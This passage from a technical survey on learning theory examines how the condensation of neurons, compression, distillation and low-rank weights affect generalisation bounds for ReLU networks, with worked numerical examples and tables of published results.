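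The network is $f(x) = \sum_j c_j\,[u_j\cdot x]_+$, with unit vectors $u_j$ and coefficients $c_j = a_j\|w_j\|$. The path norm $B$ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

1. Draw $k$ neurons independently, choosing neuron $j$ with probability $|c_j|/B$ each time. The same neuron may come up more than once.
2. Give each drawn neuron the coefficient $B/k$, with the sign of $c_j$. The path norm of the new network is exactly $B$.
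3. At any input $x$, the new network's expected output is $f(x)$, because the probabilities reproduce the original coefficients.
4. The output is an average of $k$ independent terms, each at most $BR$ in absolute value when inputs have length at most $R$. Its variance is therefore at most $B^2R^2/k$.
5. Average this over any distribution of inputs. The expected mean squared error is at most $B^2R^2/k$, so at least one draw does this well or better.

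Hence some network with $k$ neurons has a root-mean-square error of at most $BR/\sqrt k$. *On the Approximation Properties of Random ReLU Features* (2018) obtains an error of the same form for ReLU neurons with biases. A related theorem by E and colleagues guarantees a network whose squared error is at most three times the squared Barron norm divided by the number of neurons, and whose path norm is at most twice the Barron norm. The factors 3 and 2 are large enough that some random draw of neurons satisfies both conditions. For general activation functions, *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) shows that a draw meets the path norm condition with probability at least 9/20, and combines this with the probability of a small error.

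The error can also be small at every input, not just on average. The proof uses the uniform convergence argument with the roles of data and parameters exchanged. The sampled neurons act as the data, and each input defines a function to control. *Approximation power of random neural networks* uses this argument to obtain a maximum error of order $1/\sqrt k$.

With $B = 10$, an error of 0.1 may need as many as 10,000 neurons, which is more than the original network has. For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in 20 dimensions, most neurons respond weakly to most inputs. The mean square of $[u\cdot x]_+$ is 1/40, so 250 neurons are enough for an error of 0.1. With four neurons, the error might still be 0.8.

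Merging the condensed neurons leaves four neurons and introduces no error. Sampling doesn't reliably find them, since four random draws from the condensed network include all four groups only 9% of the time. The sampling guarantee depends only on the path norm, so it is the same for condensed and scattered neurons with equal path norms.

One could sample a narrow network of $k$ neurons and then count its parameters. For a margin of $\gamma$, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives an approximation term of $BR/(\gamma\sqrt k)$ and a counting term of $\sqrt{kd/n}$. In the example, with $\gamma = 1$, their sum is smallest at about 224 neurons, where it is 1.3, compared with 0.1 for the direct path-norm bound, $BR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. Covering-number proofs avoid most of this increase by sampling at many levels of accuracy instead of one, which is how Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use Maurey's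 lemma for whole weight matrices.

### When a small effective width helps

If the path norm is at most $\Lambda$, also limiting the effective width does not change the Rademacher complexity of the predictions, because a single neuron already reaches the maximum in its definition.

A small width can still help by limiting the losses instead of the predictions. Losses stay between 0 and 1 however large the predictions are, and a parameter count takes advantage of this. The path-norm bound on the gap is $4\Lambda R/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ plus the confidence term. Comparing it with the counting bound from earlier in this section, the count is smaller when

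$$k d\,\log(en/d) < 4\left(\frac{\Lambda R}{\gamma}\right)^2 .$$

The margin $\gamma$ appears only on the right-hand side because the counting bound uses the 0–1 loss. This comparison ignores the training terms, so it is fairest when every training example has a margin of at least $\gamma$.

In the example, the left side is 577 and the right side is $400/\gamma^2$. At a margin of 1, the path-norm bound on the gap is 0.44 and the counting bound is 0.52, so using the effective width does not improve the bound. The counting bound is smaller once $\gamma$ is below about 0.83, but at those margins neither bound is very informative. Both can be informative with more data. With a million examples and a margin of 0.1, the complexity terms are 0.40 for the path norm and 0.06 for the count.

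A small effective width is therefore most useful when the weights are large relative to the margin and the input has few dimensions. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, even a network with four effective neurons needs $\Lambda R/\gamma$ above 65 before the parameter-counting bound is smaller than the path-norm bound. Weight decay encourages condensation but also reduces the path norm, which makes the first condition harder to meet.

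*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) bounds the effective width of very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained with weight decay and random noise in the updates. It proves that, as the noise tends to zero, the trained network has at most $2P-1$ distinct directions, where $P$ is the number of ways in which a plane can divide the training inputs into two sets. The theorem needs few assumptions on the data, but its upper bound on the width is too large to be useful in a generalisation bound that counts parameters. With $n$ distinct inputs, $P$ is at least $n$, so the upper bound is never below $2n-1$ neurons. For 10,000 inputs in general position in 20 dimensions, it is above $10^{61}$. The trained network can have far fewer directions, as in the paper's experiment with 1,000 neurons and two inputs, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

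Another result combines width and norm in one formula. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, define a linear version of effective width: the smallest number of dimensions $r$ in which a linear space comes within $\delta$ of every neuron's output. For hidden neurons fixed independently of the sample, with output weights whose absolute values sum to $A$, their bound on the gap is of order

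$$A\left[(1+\delta)\sqrt{\frac{\min\{r,\,C_w^2d^2\}}{n}} + \delta\right]$$

plus a confidence term, where $C_w$ depends on the limit on the hidden weights. A small $r$ improves this bound, but the norm $A$ multiplies the result. With $r = 4$ and $\delta = 0$ the bound is of order $2A/\sqrt n$. For ReLU neurons with unit input vectors, the path-norm bound already has this form, even when the neurons are free to adapt to the data.

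Singh and colleagues also show that a small width can force a large norm. Their example is sparse parity, where the label is the product of a few of the $\pm1$ inputs. If the hidden neurons do not depend on which inputs determine the label, and $r$ is much smaller than $n$, an exact fit needs output weights whose sum is at least of order $n\sqrt d$. With 10,000 examples and 20 inputs, that is about 45,000, ignoring constants, so the bound is vacuous despite the small width. Networks that learn their hidden neurons can avoid this, but the formula's assumptions exclude them.

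### Deeper networks

Merging reduces the parameter count more in a deep network than in a two-layer one. A weight matrix between two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has a million entries. If each layer condenses into four groups, the merged matrix has 16. The square root of the count falls by a factor of $m/k = 250$, compared with only $\sqrt{m/k}$ in the two-layer network. Uneven condensation limits the gain. In ResNet-18, for example, the first convolutional layer condensed much less than the last, and parameters near the input contribute more to the bound.

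Outgoing weights can also cancel in more places in a deep network, because a hidden neuron has one outgoing weight for every neuron in the next layer, and merging adds up a group's outgoing weights separately for each of these. The path norm of a deep network is the sum, over all paths from an input to the output, of the absolute product of the weights along the path. By the same triangle inequality, merging never raises the path norm, but now leaves it unchanged only if the signs of the group's outgoing weights agree at every receiving neuron that affects the output. The signs may well agree in practice, because neurons with identical outputs receive identical gradients for their outgoing weights. Any differences between these weights therefore date from before the neurons aligned, and weight decay shrinks those differences.

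If the groups are of equal size and the neurons in each group have identical incoming and outgoing weights, merging leaves the products of Frobenius norms and of spectral norms unchanged at any depth. In the spectral margin bound, merging reduces the ratio for each hidden layer by a factor of $\sqrt{m/k}$. Because the formula adds these ratios, $C$ falls by at most the same factor, however many layers condense.

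Limiting the effective width could remove at most the factor $\sqrt D$ from the Frobenius bound. Golowich and colleagues point out that the narrowest possible network, a chain with one neuron per layer, computes the same functions as a single ReLU neuron, and this class already has a complexity of order $MR/\sqrt n$ in the worst case.

Maurey's argument becomes harder with depth, and here width reappears. Barron and Klusowski (2018), in *Approximation and Estimation for High-Dimensional Deep Learning Networks*, sample complete paths through the network instead of single neurons. Let $V$ be the path norm, now with absolute input weights instead of lengths, and let $p_{\ell j}$ be the share of $V$ that passes through neuron $j$ of hidden layer $\ell$. As Theisen, Klusowski and colleagues (2019), in *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling*, restate the theorem, $N$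 sampled paths give a root-mean-square error of at most

$$\frac{V}{\sqrt N}\Big(1 + \sum_{\ell}\sum_j \sqrt{p_{\ell j}}\Big)$$

for a network with one output and input coordinates between $-1$ and 1. The inner sum is $\sqrt m$ when all $m$ neurons in a layer have equal shares, and smaller when a few dominate. It appears because each neuron's own inputs are also sampled. A neuron with a small share lies on few of the sampled paths, so the estimate of its output is poor.

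Condensation reduces this factor. With two hidden layers of 1,000 equally important neurons, the expression in brackets is 64. After merging each layer into four equal groups, it is 5, and reaching the same accuracy takes 165 times fewer paths. Theisen and colleagues use the sampled networks to derive covering numbers, and from those, generalisation bounds, so fewer paths should also give a smaller bound.

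However, the dependence on width seems to come from the proof. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) samples one layer at a time, and its error terms depend on the widths of the new layers but not on the width of the original network. The ReLU bound of Golowich and colleagues for sums of absolute weights has no width factor either. We can apply it by rescaling each hidden neuron so that its absolute input weights sum to 1 and multiplying its outgoing weights to compensate. The absolute weights of the output neuron then sum to $V$, and the complexity is at most of order $V\sqrt{(D+\log d)/n}$. For the network with two hidden layers and 20 inputs, $\sqrt{D+\log d}$ is 2.4 both before and after merging. Ignoring constants and other logarithms, that is about half the path-sampling factor for the merged network.

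## Can a bound use a width that is known only after training?

The bound of 0.52 for the merged network assumes that the width was fixed at four before the data were seen. In practice, the effective width is known only after examining the trained weights. Choosing the function class at that point would defeat its purpose, because any class containing a single network has Rademacher complexity zero, even if that network has memorised random labels.

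### A bound for every width at once

For exact condensation, the difficulty is easy to resolve. The merged network computes the same function as the wide one, so a bound for the merged network covers both. The merged network belongs to the class $\mathcal{F}_4$ of all networks with four hidden neurons, which does not depend on the data. We don't need to know in advance that four is the right number, as long as the bounds for $\mathcal{F}_1$, $\mathcal{F}_2$, $\mathcal{F}_3$ and so on all hold at once.

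To ensure this, divide the allowed failure probability $\delta$ among the widths and give width $k$ the share

$$\delta_k = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The sum of $1/k^2$ over all positive integers is $\pi^2/6$, so the shares add up to $\delta$. By the union bound (the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities), all the bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. One can then use the bound for whatever width the trained network has. The only change to the formula is that $\log(2/\delta)$ becomes $\log(2/\delta) + \log(\pi^2k^2/6)$.

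This raises a term of the form $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(\pi^2k^2/6)}{2n}},$$

which is 0.013 for $k = 4$ and $n = 10{,}000$. The Rademacher bound contains three such terms, and together they rise from 0.041 to 0.056. The bound for the merged network therefore goes from 0.52 to 0.54. For an effective width of 1,000, the price per term would still be only 0.027.

Finding the narrowest equivalent network can be hard, but any other narrow network that computes the same function still gives a valid, though looser, bound. In a deep network, each hidden layer has its own width, and the shares for those widths are multiplied together. Ten hidden layers with an effective width of four each would add 0.040 per term.

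### When neurons are only nearly aligned

Merging neurons that are only nearly aligned changes the function. As in the sampling argument, write the network as $f(x) = \sum_j c_j\,[u_j\cdot x]_+$ with unit vectors $u_j$ and path norm $\Lambda = \sum_j |c_j|$. Suppose every $u_j$ lies within an angle $\theta$ (in radians) of the representative direction $v_j$ of its group. Let $g$ be the network with $v_j$ in place of $u_j$. The neurons in each group of $g$ have exactly the same direction, so $g$ merges into $k$ neurons.

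The earlier bound on the output change, which used cosine similarity, becomes simpler in terms of the angle. Two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ are at most $\theta$ apart, so every input of length at most $R$ satisfies

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \sum_j |c_j|\,\|u_j - v_j\|\,\|x\| \le \Lambda R\,\theta .$$

With a path norm of 10, inputs of length at most 1 and an angle of 0.01 radians (about half a degree), merging changes the output by at most 0.1. If the loss has slope at most 1, the population risk of $f$ is at most 0.1 above that of $g$, and the training loss of $g$ is at most 0.1 above that of $f$. Merging therefore adds at most 0.2 to the bound on the gap.

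For classification, large margins can absorb the merging error. Let $\epsilon = \Lambda R\theta$. Wherever $f$ predicts the wrong label, its margin is at most zero, so the margin of $g$ is at most $\epsilon$. The counting argument for width $k$ limits how much more often this happens on new data than on the sample, because comparing the margin with a fixed $\epsilon$ instead of zero does not raise the limit on the number of labellings. On the sample, a margin of at most $\epsilon$ for $g$ means a margin of at most $2\epsilon$ for $f$. Hence

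$$\text{error rate of } f \;\le\; \text{share of training examples where } f \text{ has margin at most } 2\epsilon \;+\; \text{counting bound for width } k .$$

If all the training margins are above $2\epsilon$, merging costs nothing.

A smaller angle requires smaller margins but may split the neurons into more groups. The steepness of this trade-off depends on whether the network has condensed. The table uses the two artificial layers of 1,000 neurons from the discussion of thresholds, with one input and a bias. One layer has evenly scattered directions, and the other has four groups, each one degree wide. The path norm is 10, the input vectors (including the bias coordinate) have length at most 1, and there are 10,000 examples. The table omits confidence terms.

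| Angle $\theta$ | Margin needed | Groups, scattered | Counting bound, scattered | Groups, condensed | Counting bound, condensed | Path-norm bound, either layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 32 | 0.49 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 63 | 0.69 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 250 | 1.38 | 4 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 36 | 0.52 | 20 |

Merging does not improve the bound for the scattered layer, since the path-norm bound is smaller wherever either bound is informative. For the condensed layer, the counting bound stays at 0.17 down to a margin of 0.2, where the path-norm bound is already vacuous. One can also choose the tolerance $\epsilon$ after training from a list such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which loosens the bound about as much as choosing the width does.

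A weighted average of the angles can replace the largest angle, because the sum in the derivation weights each neuron by its share of the path norm. The angle therefore need not be small for every neuron. Deleting neuron $j$ changes the output by at most $|a_j|\,\|w_j\|\,R$, so scattered neurons with almost no amplitude, like those left over in the weight-decay experiment, need not count towards $k$.

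### Compression bounds

In a deep network, an error from merging one layer passes through all the later layers, which could magnify it by up to the product of their spectral norms. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, found that trained networks magnify errors much less than this worst case. They tested VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. When they added random noise with 10% of the input's norm to one layer's input, the relative size of the error shrank rapidly in the later layers.

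They use this stability to replace the trained network $f$ with a network $g$ that has fewer parameters. Suppose that $g$ has $q$ parameters with $r$ possible values each, and that its outputs are within $\gamma$ of those of $f$ on every training input. Then, with high probability,

$$\text{error rate of } g \le \text{share of training examples where } f \text{ has margin at most } \gamma + O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{q\log r}{n}}\Big).$$

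The proof uses the argument for finite classes, since there are only $r^q$ possible networks $g$. One can use any property of $f$ measured on the training data to find $g$, as long as the set of possible $g$ is fixed in advance.

The same argument improves the result for the merged network with 84 weights. If each weight is a 32-bit number, there are at most $2^{2688}$ such networks, and the finite-class bound on the gap is 0.31, compared with 0.54 from counting labellings. Rounding the merged weights to 32 bits changes the outputs very slightly, but a small margin is enough to allow for this. With 16 bits per weight, the bound would be 0.22. For the original 21,000 weights at 32 bits, the bound is 4.8.

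Arora and colleagues compress each weight matrix $W$ using random matrices $M_1, \dots, M_s$, which have entries $+1$ or $-1$ and are drawn before seeing the data. For each $M_i$, they multiply its entries by the corresponding entries of $W$ and store only the sum of the products. To approximate $W$, they multiply each $M_i$ by its stored sum and average the results. The error resembles random noise, so later layers dampen it.

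Layers differ greatly in how many numbers they need. By their formula, ignoring constants, logarithms and factors of depth, the ninth layer of VGG-19 needs about 37,000 numbers instead of 1.18 million, and the twelfth about 23,000 instead of 2.36 million. The first layer barely compresses, and for the fourth and sixth layers the formula gives four to six times the actual number of parameters. The last layer of ResNet-18 also condensed more than the first. But random projection does not detect aligned neurons, so a layer can be compressible in this sense without having condensed.

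The theorem's main weakness is that it bounds the error of $g$, not of $f$. The two networks agree on the training inputs, but $f$ could behave differently elsewhere. For example, a function that equals $g$ on the sample and $-g$ everywhere else compresses to $g$, but if the error rate of $g$ on new data is close to 0, the function's is close to 1. Arora and colleagues point out that the problem disappears if the two networks have similar losses at every input. Exact merging satisfies this condition, and the angular bound ensures it for nearly aligned neurons in a two-layer network.

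### From the compressed network back to the original

*Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended the bound to the original network. The proof requires a randomised compression that works, with probability at least $1 - 1/n$, at any given input where certain measured quantities are small, such as how much the ReLU shrinks a layer's signal. Because these quantities are known only after training, the proof rounds them up to values on a fixed list and takes a union bound over the list, much like the union bound over widths. A network with $D$ layers has $2D+1$ quantities with $n$ values each, which adds $(2D+1)\log n$ to the logarithm of the class size.

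The bound of Grønlund and colleagues is also smaller when the training margins are good. If $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the total class size divided by $n$, the older bound exceeds the training term by an amount of order $\sqrt\Delta$. They reduce this to order $\Delta$ when no training example has a small margin. As a simpler example, they compress a weighted vote of many classifiers by drawing a few classifiers at random, in proportion to their weights. This is the same idea as sampling neurons in Maurey's lemma, and here too the resulting bound covers the original vote.

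A different approach bounds the gap of $f$ by the gap of $g$ plus the difference between the two gaps. *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura, 2019) controls this difference with local Rademacher complexity, which considers only those functions in a class that have a mean square below some limit. If $f$ and $g$ are close on the data, the difference of their losses is one of these functions, and functions with a small mean square cannot correlate strongly with random signs. When the local complexity is small enough, a compression error of $\hat r$ adds only about $\hat r/\sqrt n$ to the bound. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 with 10,000 examples adds 0.001, while the angular argument for a Lipschitz loss adds 0.2.

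However, the local complexity depends on which original networks are possible. If they include every wide network, the bound again depends on the full number of parameters, which Suzuki and colleagues describe as unavoidable. They therefore assume that the trained network has further structure, such as weight matrices that are close to low rank. Condensation could provide this structure instead. Before seeing the data, one can define the class of networks with path norm at most $\Lambda$ whose neurons lie within an angle $\theta$ of some $k$ directions. A union bound can then cover different values of $k$, $\theta$ and $\Lambda$.

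### Distillation

Merging works only if the neurons are aligned. Distillation, which trains a simpler network $g$ to imitate the outputs of $f$, is more general. In *Generalization bounds via distillation*, Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021) showed how to derive a bound for $f$ from the bound for $g$. They bound the error rate of $f$ by twice the expected distance between the two networks' predicted class probabilities, plus twice the average probability that $g$ assigns to wrong labels. The first term does not involve labels, so one can estimate it on $m$ additional unlabelled inputs. The second term involves only the simpler network.

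The bound still includes the complexity of the original class, because the theorem allows $f$ and $g$ to depend on the additional inputs. But this complexity is for a sample of size $m$ instead of $n$, so generating more inputs makes it smaller. By the parameter-counting bound, $m$ must be well above the number of parameters of $f$ for this term to be small.

The additional inputs must also cover the true input distribution. Hsu and colleagues draw half of them uniformly from the whole input space and the other half near training inputs. For smooth distributions, the expected distance between the networks on real inputs is then at most about four times the distance on the generated ones, plus a correction that goes to zero as $n$ grows. In high dimensions the correction shrinks very slowly. For 784-pixel images, multiplying $n$ by a thousand reduces its main factor by less than 1%. Half of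 the generated images are also pure noise, on which two good classifiers may disagree.

Hsu and colleagues gradually simplified a small residual network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound fell by a factor of about $10^{10}$ while the test error hardly changed, but standard bounds on the generalisation gap started at around $10^{15}$, so they remained vacuous. Hsu and colleagues also trained six-layer networks with 64, 256 and 1,024 neurons per layer on MNIST until the training error was zero. Before distillation, the normalised margins (the margins divided by the complexity bound) differed greatly between widths, although the test errors were similar. After distillation, their distributions were nearly identical. So distilling a network into a simpler one can remove most of a bound's dependence on width, whether or not the neurons have condensed.

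Hsu and colleagues also tried to avoid additional inputs. Their proof replaces $f$ with a narrower network whose width depends on $f$ and on the data, and the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. Sampling neurons from a two-layer network and then counting parameters gives the same $n^{-1/4}$ rate. An exactly condensed network avoids this slower rate because its narrow version has no approximation error.

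*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) works in the opposite direction. It bounds the generalisation gap of the smaller, imitating network using the gap of the original wide network and the divergence between the two training processes. This is useful for someone who plans to deploy the smaller network, but it does not help to certify the wide one.

### Certifying a network through a surrogate

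Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) point out in *Bound to Disagree* that the bounds of Suzuki and colleagues and of Hsu and colleagues contain unspecified constants, so nobody can compute their exact values. Their own method gives explicit numbers, but it needs a surrogate $h$ with a good bound and a set of unlabelled inputs that neither network used in training.

Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is also wrong or the two networks disagree. Hence

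$$\text{error rate of } f \le \text{error rate of } h + \text{probability that } f \text{ and } h \text{ disagree}.$$

The surrogate's own bound covers the first term. For the second, both networks are fixed before the unlabelled inputs arrive, so the number of disagreements follows a binomial distribution. An exact binomial calculation then bounds the probability of disagreement, regardless of the complexity of $f$. If the networks agree on all of 10,000 inputs, they disagree on at most 0.05% of new inputs, with 99% confidence.

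Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network on MNIST and to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After removing a validation set, they set aside a fifth of the remaining training data and used it without labels to measure disagreement. The table shows the resulting bounds on the original networks' error rates, averaged over five runs.

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
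| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Network with random weights around trained values (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Network trained on a subset selected by the Pick-To-Learn algorithm | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Measured test error of the original network | 0.50% | 5.84% |

A norm-based bound for the same networks exceeded $10^8$% on MNIST and $10^{21}$% on CIFAR-10.

The disagreement term can be large. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate had a bound of 20.2%, and disagreement added another 15 percentage points. Much of this is unavoidable, because the surrogate's test error was 15.0%, and the rate at which two networks disagree is at least the difference between their error rates.

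These results are weaker evidence about simplicity than they may seem. The best surrogate is an ordinary network trained on a random subset of the labelled examples. Its bound comes from testing it on the remaining ones, so the bound does not depend on the network's complexity. The compressed surrogate's description takes up about 30 to 40 bytes, but this counts only adjustments to a network already trained on separate data, and on CIFAR-10 these adjustments brought little or no improvement. If the 9,000 or so inputs in the CIFAR-10 disagreement set had labels, testing ResNet-18 on them directly would give a bound of about 6.5%. The method is therefore most useful when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are scarce.

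If the surrogate learns from the unlabelled inputs, the disagreement bound must hold for all possible surrogates at once, which requires another union bound. Bazinet and colleagues tested this on Amazon product reviews with two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, using a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, and the measured test losses were 0.012 and 0.010 respectively.

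They also used disagreement to compare a model with a copy whose weights are stored at lower precision. With 4 bits per weight, the bound on the difference in error rates was about 2% in the best cases. This comparison doesn't require a separate bound for either model.

A merged network would be a natural surrogate for a condensed one, since it should rarely disagree with the network it came from. In the example with 10,000 training examples, suppose that the neurons are only nearly aligned and that the merged network makes the same predictions as the original on 10,000 fresh unlabelled inputs. The original network's bound is then less than 0.001 above the merged network's bound of 0.31. This argument needs no condition on the angles or the path norm, and it also works for deep networks.

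### Certificates and predictions

All of these bounds are certificates computed after training, from the network's measured width or from a surrogate. They remain valid even if nobody understands why the network condensed. But nobody can use them to predict before training how many examples will be enough, because the same network trained on other data might not condense. Such a prediction needs a theorem about what training does.

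Predicting the effective width correctly barely lowers the bound. Knowing in advance that the width would be four would let us assign the whole failure probability to $\mathcal{F}_4$, which would reduce the bound by about 0.015. A theorem that also gave the four directions of the neurons would help far more. With those directions fixed in advance, only four output coefficients remain free, and the counting bound, excluding the confidence term, falls from 0.48 to 0.08.

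Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, provide a way to turn such knowledge about training into a bound. Imagine two independent samples of $n$ examples, and build a mixed sample by taking the $i$-th example from one or the other according to a random sign $\sigma_i$. There are $2^n$ mixed samples. Let $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ be the set of functions that the training algorithm returns on all of them. The algorithm-dependent Rademacher complexity is the ordinary complexity of this set's losses, measured on one of the two samples, $S_+$. The expected gap of the trained function satisfies

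$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f) - \hat L(f)\big] \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_{S_+}(\ell\circ\hat{\mathcal{F}}).$$

The set $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ depends on the data, which is allowed because it does not depend on the signs. The usual proof replaces the trained function with the worst function in a class, then introduces a second sample and random swaps. Sachs and colleagues make this replacement after the swaps, so the maximum only has to cover functions that training could return on some mix of the two samples. If training uses random initial weights or random batches, one fixes these random choices first and applies the result to each case.

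The bound on the expected gap requires small complexity only on average over pairs of samples. The high-probability bound of Sachs and colleagues requires it for essentially every pair, because replacing one example might change the trained function completely. The factor of 2 also becomes 4. For the class of networks with four neurons, this makes the bound slightly larger than 1, compared with 0.54 from the union bound over widths. With four fixed directions it would be about 0.22.

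Without further knowledge, the method gives no useful bound, since $2^n$ different functions could produce every pattern of signs. Sachs and colleagues obtain a useful bound for stochastic gradient descent when the loss is smooth and strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Each training step then brings any two sets of weights closer together by at least a fixed factor. After enough steps, the result depends almost entirely on the examples in the last $s$ steps, where $s$ grows only with $\log n$, so the $2^n$ mixed samples lead to at most $2^s$ noticeably different results.

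This argument does not apply to neural networks, because a strongly convex loss has only one minimum, while exchanging two different hidden neurons gives new weights with the same loss. For condensed networks, one would have to prove that training produces few groups on nearly all the mixed samples, not just the one used for training. Improving on the certificate would also require showing that the groups' directions barely change from one mixed sample to another. The early-alignment theorem of Boursier and Flammarion is a start, because its directions are averages over the training data and should be fairly stable in large samples. But it covers only the beginning of training from very small weights, before further groups form.

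## What do bounds gain from low-rank weights, sparse activity and shared weights?

A wide network can be simpler than its parameter count suggests if its weight matrices have low rank, if only a few of its neurons are active on any one input, or if many of its weights are copies of each other. Published bounds use each of these properties. A condensed network always has low-rank and shared weights, but most of its neurons may be active on the same input.

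### Weight decay and rank-one weights

Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, study two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss, small batches and weight decay. Their argument starts from the gradient of the loss on a single example with respect to the hidden weight matrix $W$:

$$G_i = e_i\,(a \circ s_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

Here $e_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ is the error, and $a \circ s_i$ is the vector of output weights with the inactive neurons' entries set to zero. Every row of $G_i$ is a multiple of $x_i$, so $G_i$ has rank at most one.

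Suppose training reaches a point where the gradient, including the weight decay term $\mu W$, is zero on every batch of $B$ examples, with $B$ smaller than $n$. Exchanging one example in a batch for another leaves the gradient at zero, so $G_i$ must be the same matrix for all examples. The average of the $G_i$ over a batch must cancel $\mu W$, so $W = -G_i/\mu$, which has rank at most one. If the strength of the weight decay varies between examples, Chen and colleagues prove that the rank is at most two.

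Batch gradients are never exactly zero, so a second theorem assumes only that each has a Frobenius norm of at most $\epsilon$. With constant weight decay, $W$ is then within about $2B\epsilon/\mu$ of a rank-one matrix.

A low rank reduces the number of parameters. One can write a matrix of rank $r$ as the product of an $m \times r$ and an $r \times d$ matrix, which together have $r(m+d)$ entries instead of $md$. By the pseudo-dimension bound of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, the gap for networks with bounded outputs improves from order

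$$\sqrt{\frac{md\,\log m\,\log n}{n}} \qquad\text{to}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{(m+d)\,\log m\,\log n}{n}} .$$

### A problem with the assumption

The zero-gradient condition requires $W = -G_i/\mu$ for every $i$, so each row of $W$ must be a multiple of every training input. Unless all the inputs are parallel, this forces $W = 0$, and the network outputs a constant. The same is true if the weight decay varies between examples. Chen and colleagues state their improved generalisation bound under this condition, so on ordinary data the bound covers only constant functions.

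The approximate theorem has a similar weakness. Two batches that differ in one example have gradients within $2\epsilon$ of each other, so $G_i$ and $G_j$ are within $2B\epsilon$. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are perpendicular, then

$$\|G_i\|_F^2 + \|G_j\|_F^2 = \|G_i - G_j\|_F^2 \le (2B\epsilon)^2 ,$$

so both gradients are small. If every example has a perpendicular partner, $W$ is within $(2B+1)\epsilon/\mu$ of the zero matrix. That is almost the same distance as the theorem allows from a rank-one matrix, so the theorem says little about rank.

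The distances are also large in practice. In an experiment on house prices with batches of 16, the largest batch gradient in the last epoch had a norm just under 12. With $\epsilon = 12$ and $\mu = 1$, the theorem allows a distance of 384, but the weight matrix itself would have a Frobenius norm of only about 128 under standard Kaiming initialisation. For MNIST, with batches of 64 and a largest gradient norm of 92, the allowed distance is about 11,800 and the matrix norm about 256.

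The counting argument doesn't depend on any of this. One can measure the rank of the trained matrix and take a union bound over ranks, as for widths.

### The housing and MNIST experiments

Strong weight decay produced nearly rank-one matrices in both experiments, though the theorem doesn't explain why. The first network had 8,192 hidden neurons and predicted house prices in California districts from eight features. Chen and colleagues trained it on 1,800 districts and tested it on 600. The second network had 32,768 hidden neurons and predicted MNIST digits as numbers from 0 to 9, with 9,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

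| | House prices | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank with weak weight decay | almost full ($\mu \le 0.01$) | about 600 ($\mu = 10^{-5}$) |
| Stable rank with strong weight decay | close to 1 ($\mu = 0.1$ and 1) | about 1 ($\mu = 1$) |
| Weight decay with the smallest gap | $\mu = 0.05$ | $\mu = 1$ |

The gap here is the difference between test and training error. A small gap doesn't imply good predictions, because a network that outputs a constant has almost no gap. On the housing data, weight decay also raised the training error. Chen and colleagues plot the absolute value of the gap, which reaches zero as test error drops below training error, so some of the smallest values may be due to chance.

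For the MNIST network, the improved bound is still vacuous. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it falls from

$$\sqrt{\frac{32{,}768 \times 784}{9{,}000}} \approx 53 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{32{,}768 + 784}{9{,}000}} \approx 1.9 .$$

With the two logarithms, the figures are 520 and 19. If the neurons had fully condensed into $k$ groups, the count would be about $kd$. The resulting figure would be 0.59 for four groups and would stay below 1 for up to eleven, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The explicit counting bound derived earlier for the 0–1 loss is 1.09 with 9,000 images even for a single neuron, so full condensation would not bring that bound below 1 on this data set.

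### Low rank is not condensation

The width $m$ remains in the low-rank bound because each neuron still has its own coefficients. If a network's neurons form $k$ groups with shared directions, its weight matrix has rank at most $k$, but a matrix of rank at most $k$ does not imply that the neurons form $k$ such groups.

First, a matrix of rank two can contain any number of directions, as in the earlier example with 1,000 vectors around a circle. If the vectors cover only half the circle, so that no two are opposite, the effective width is 1,000.

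Second, the weight matrix usually leaves out the biases. In the network

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m c_j\,[u\cdot x - t_j]_+$$

every neuron has the same input weights, so the rank is one. If the thresholds $t_j$ all differ, however, no two neurons merge. The network is a function of the single number $u \cdot x$ with $m$ adjustable kinks, and such functions can take any values at $m$ points along a line. The class of rank-one networks therefore has a VC dimension of at least $m$, and no better proof could remove $m$ from a bound that only counts parameters. A stable rank near one, as in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, doesn't show that the neurons have condensed.

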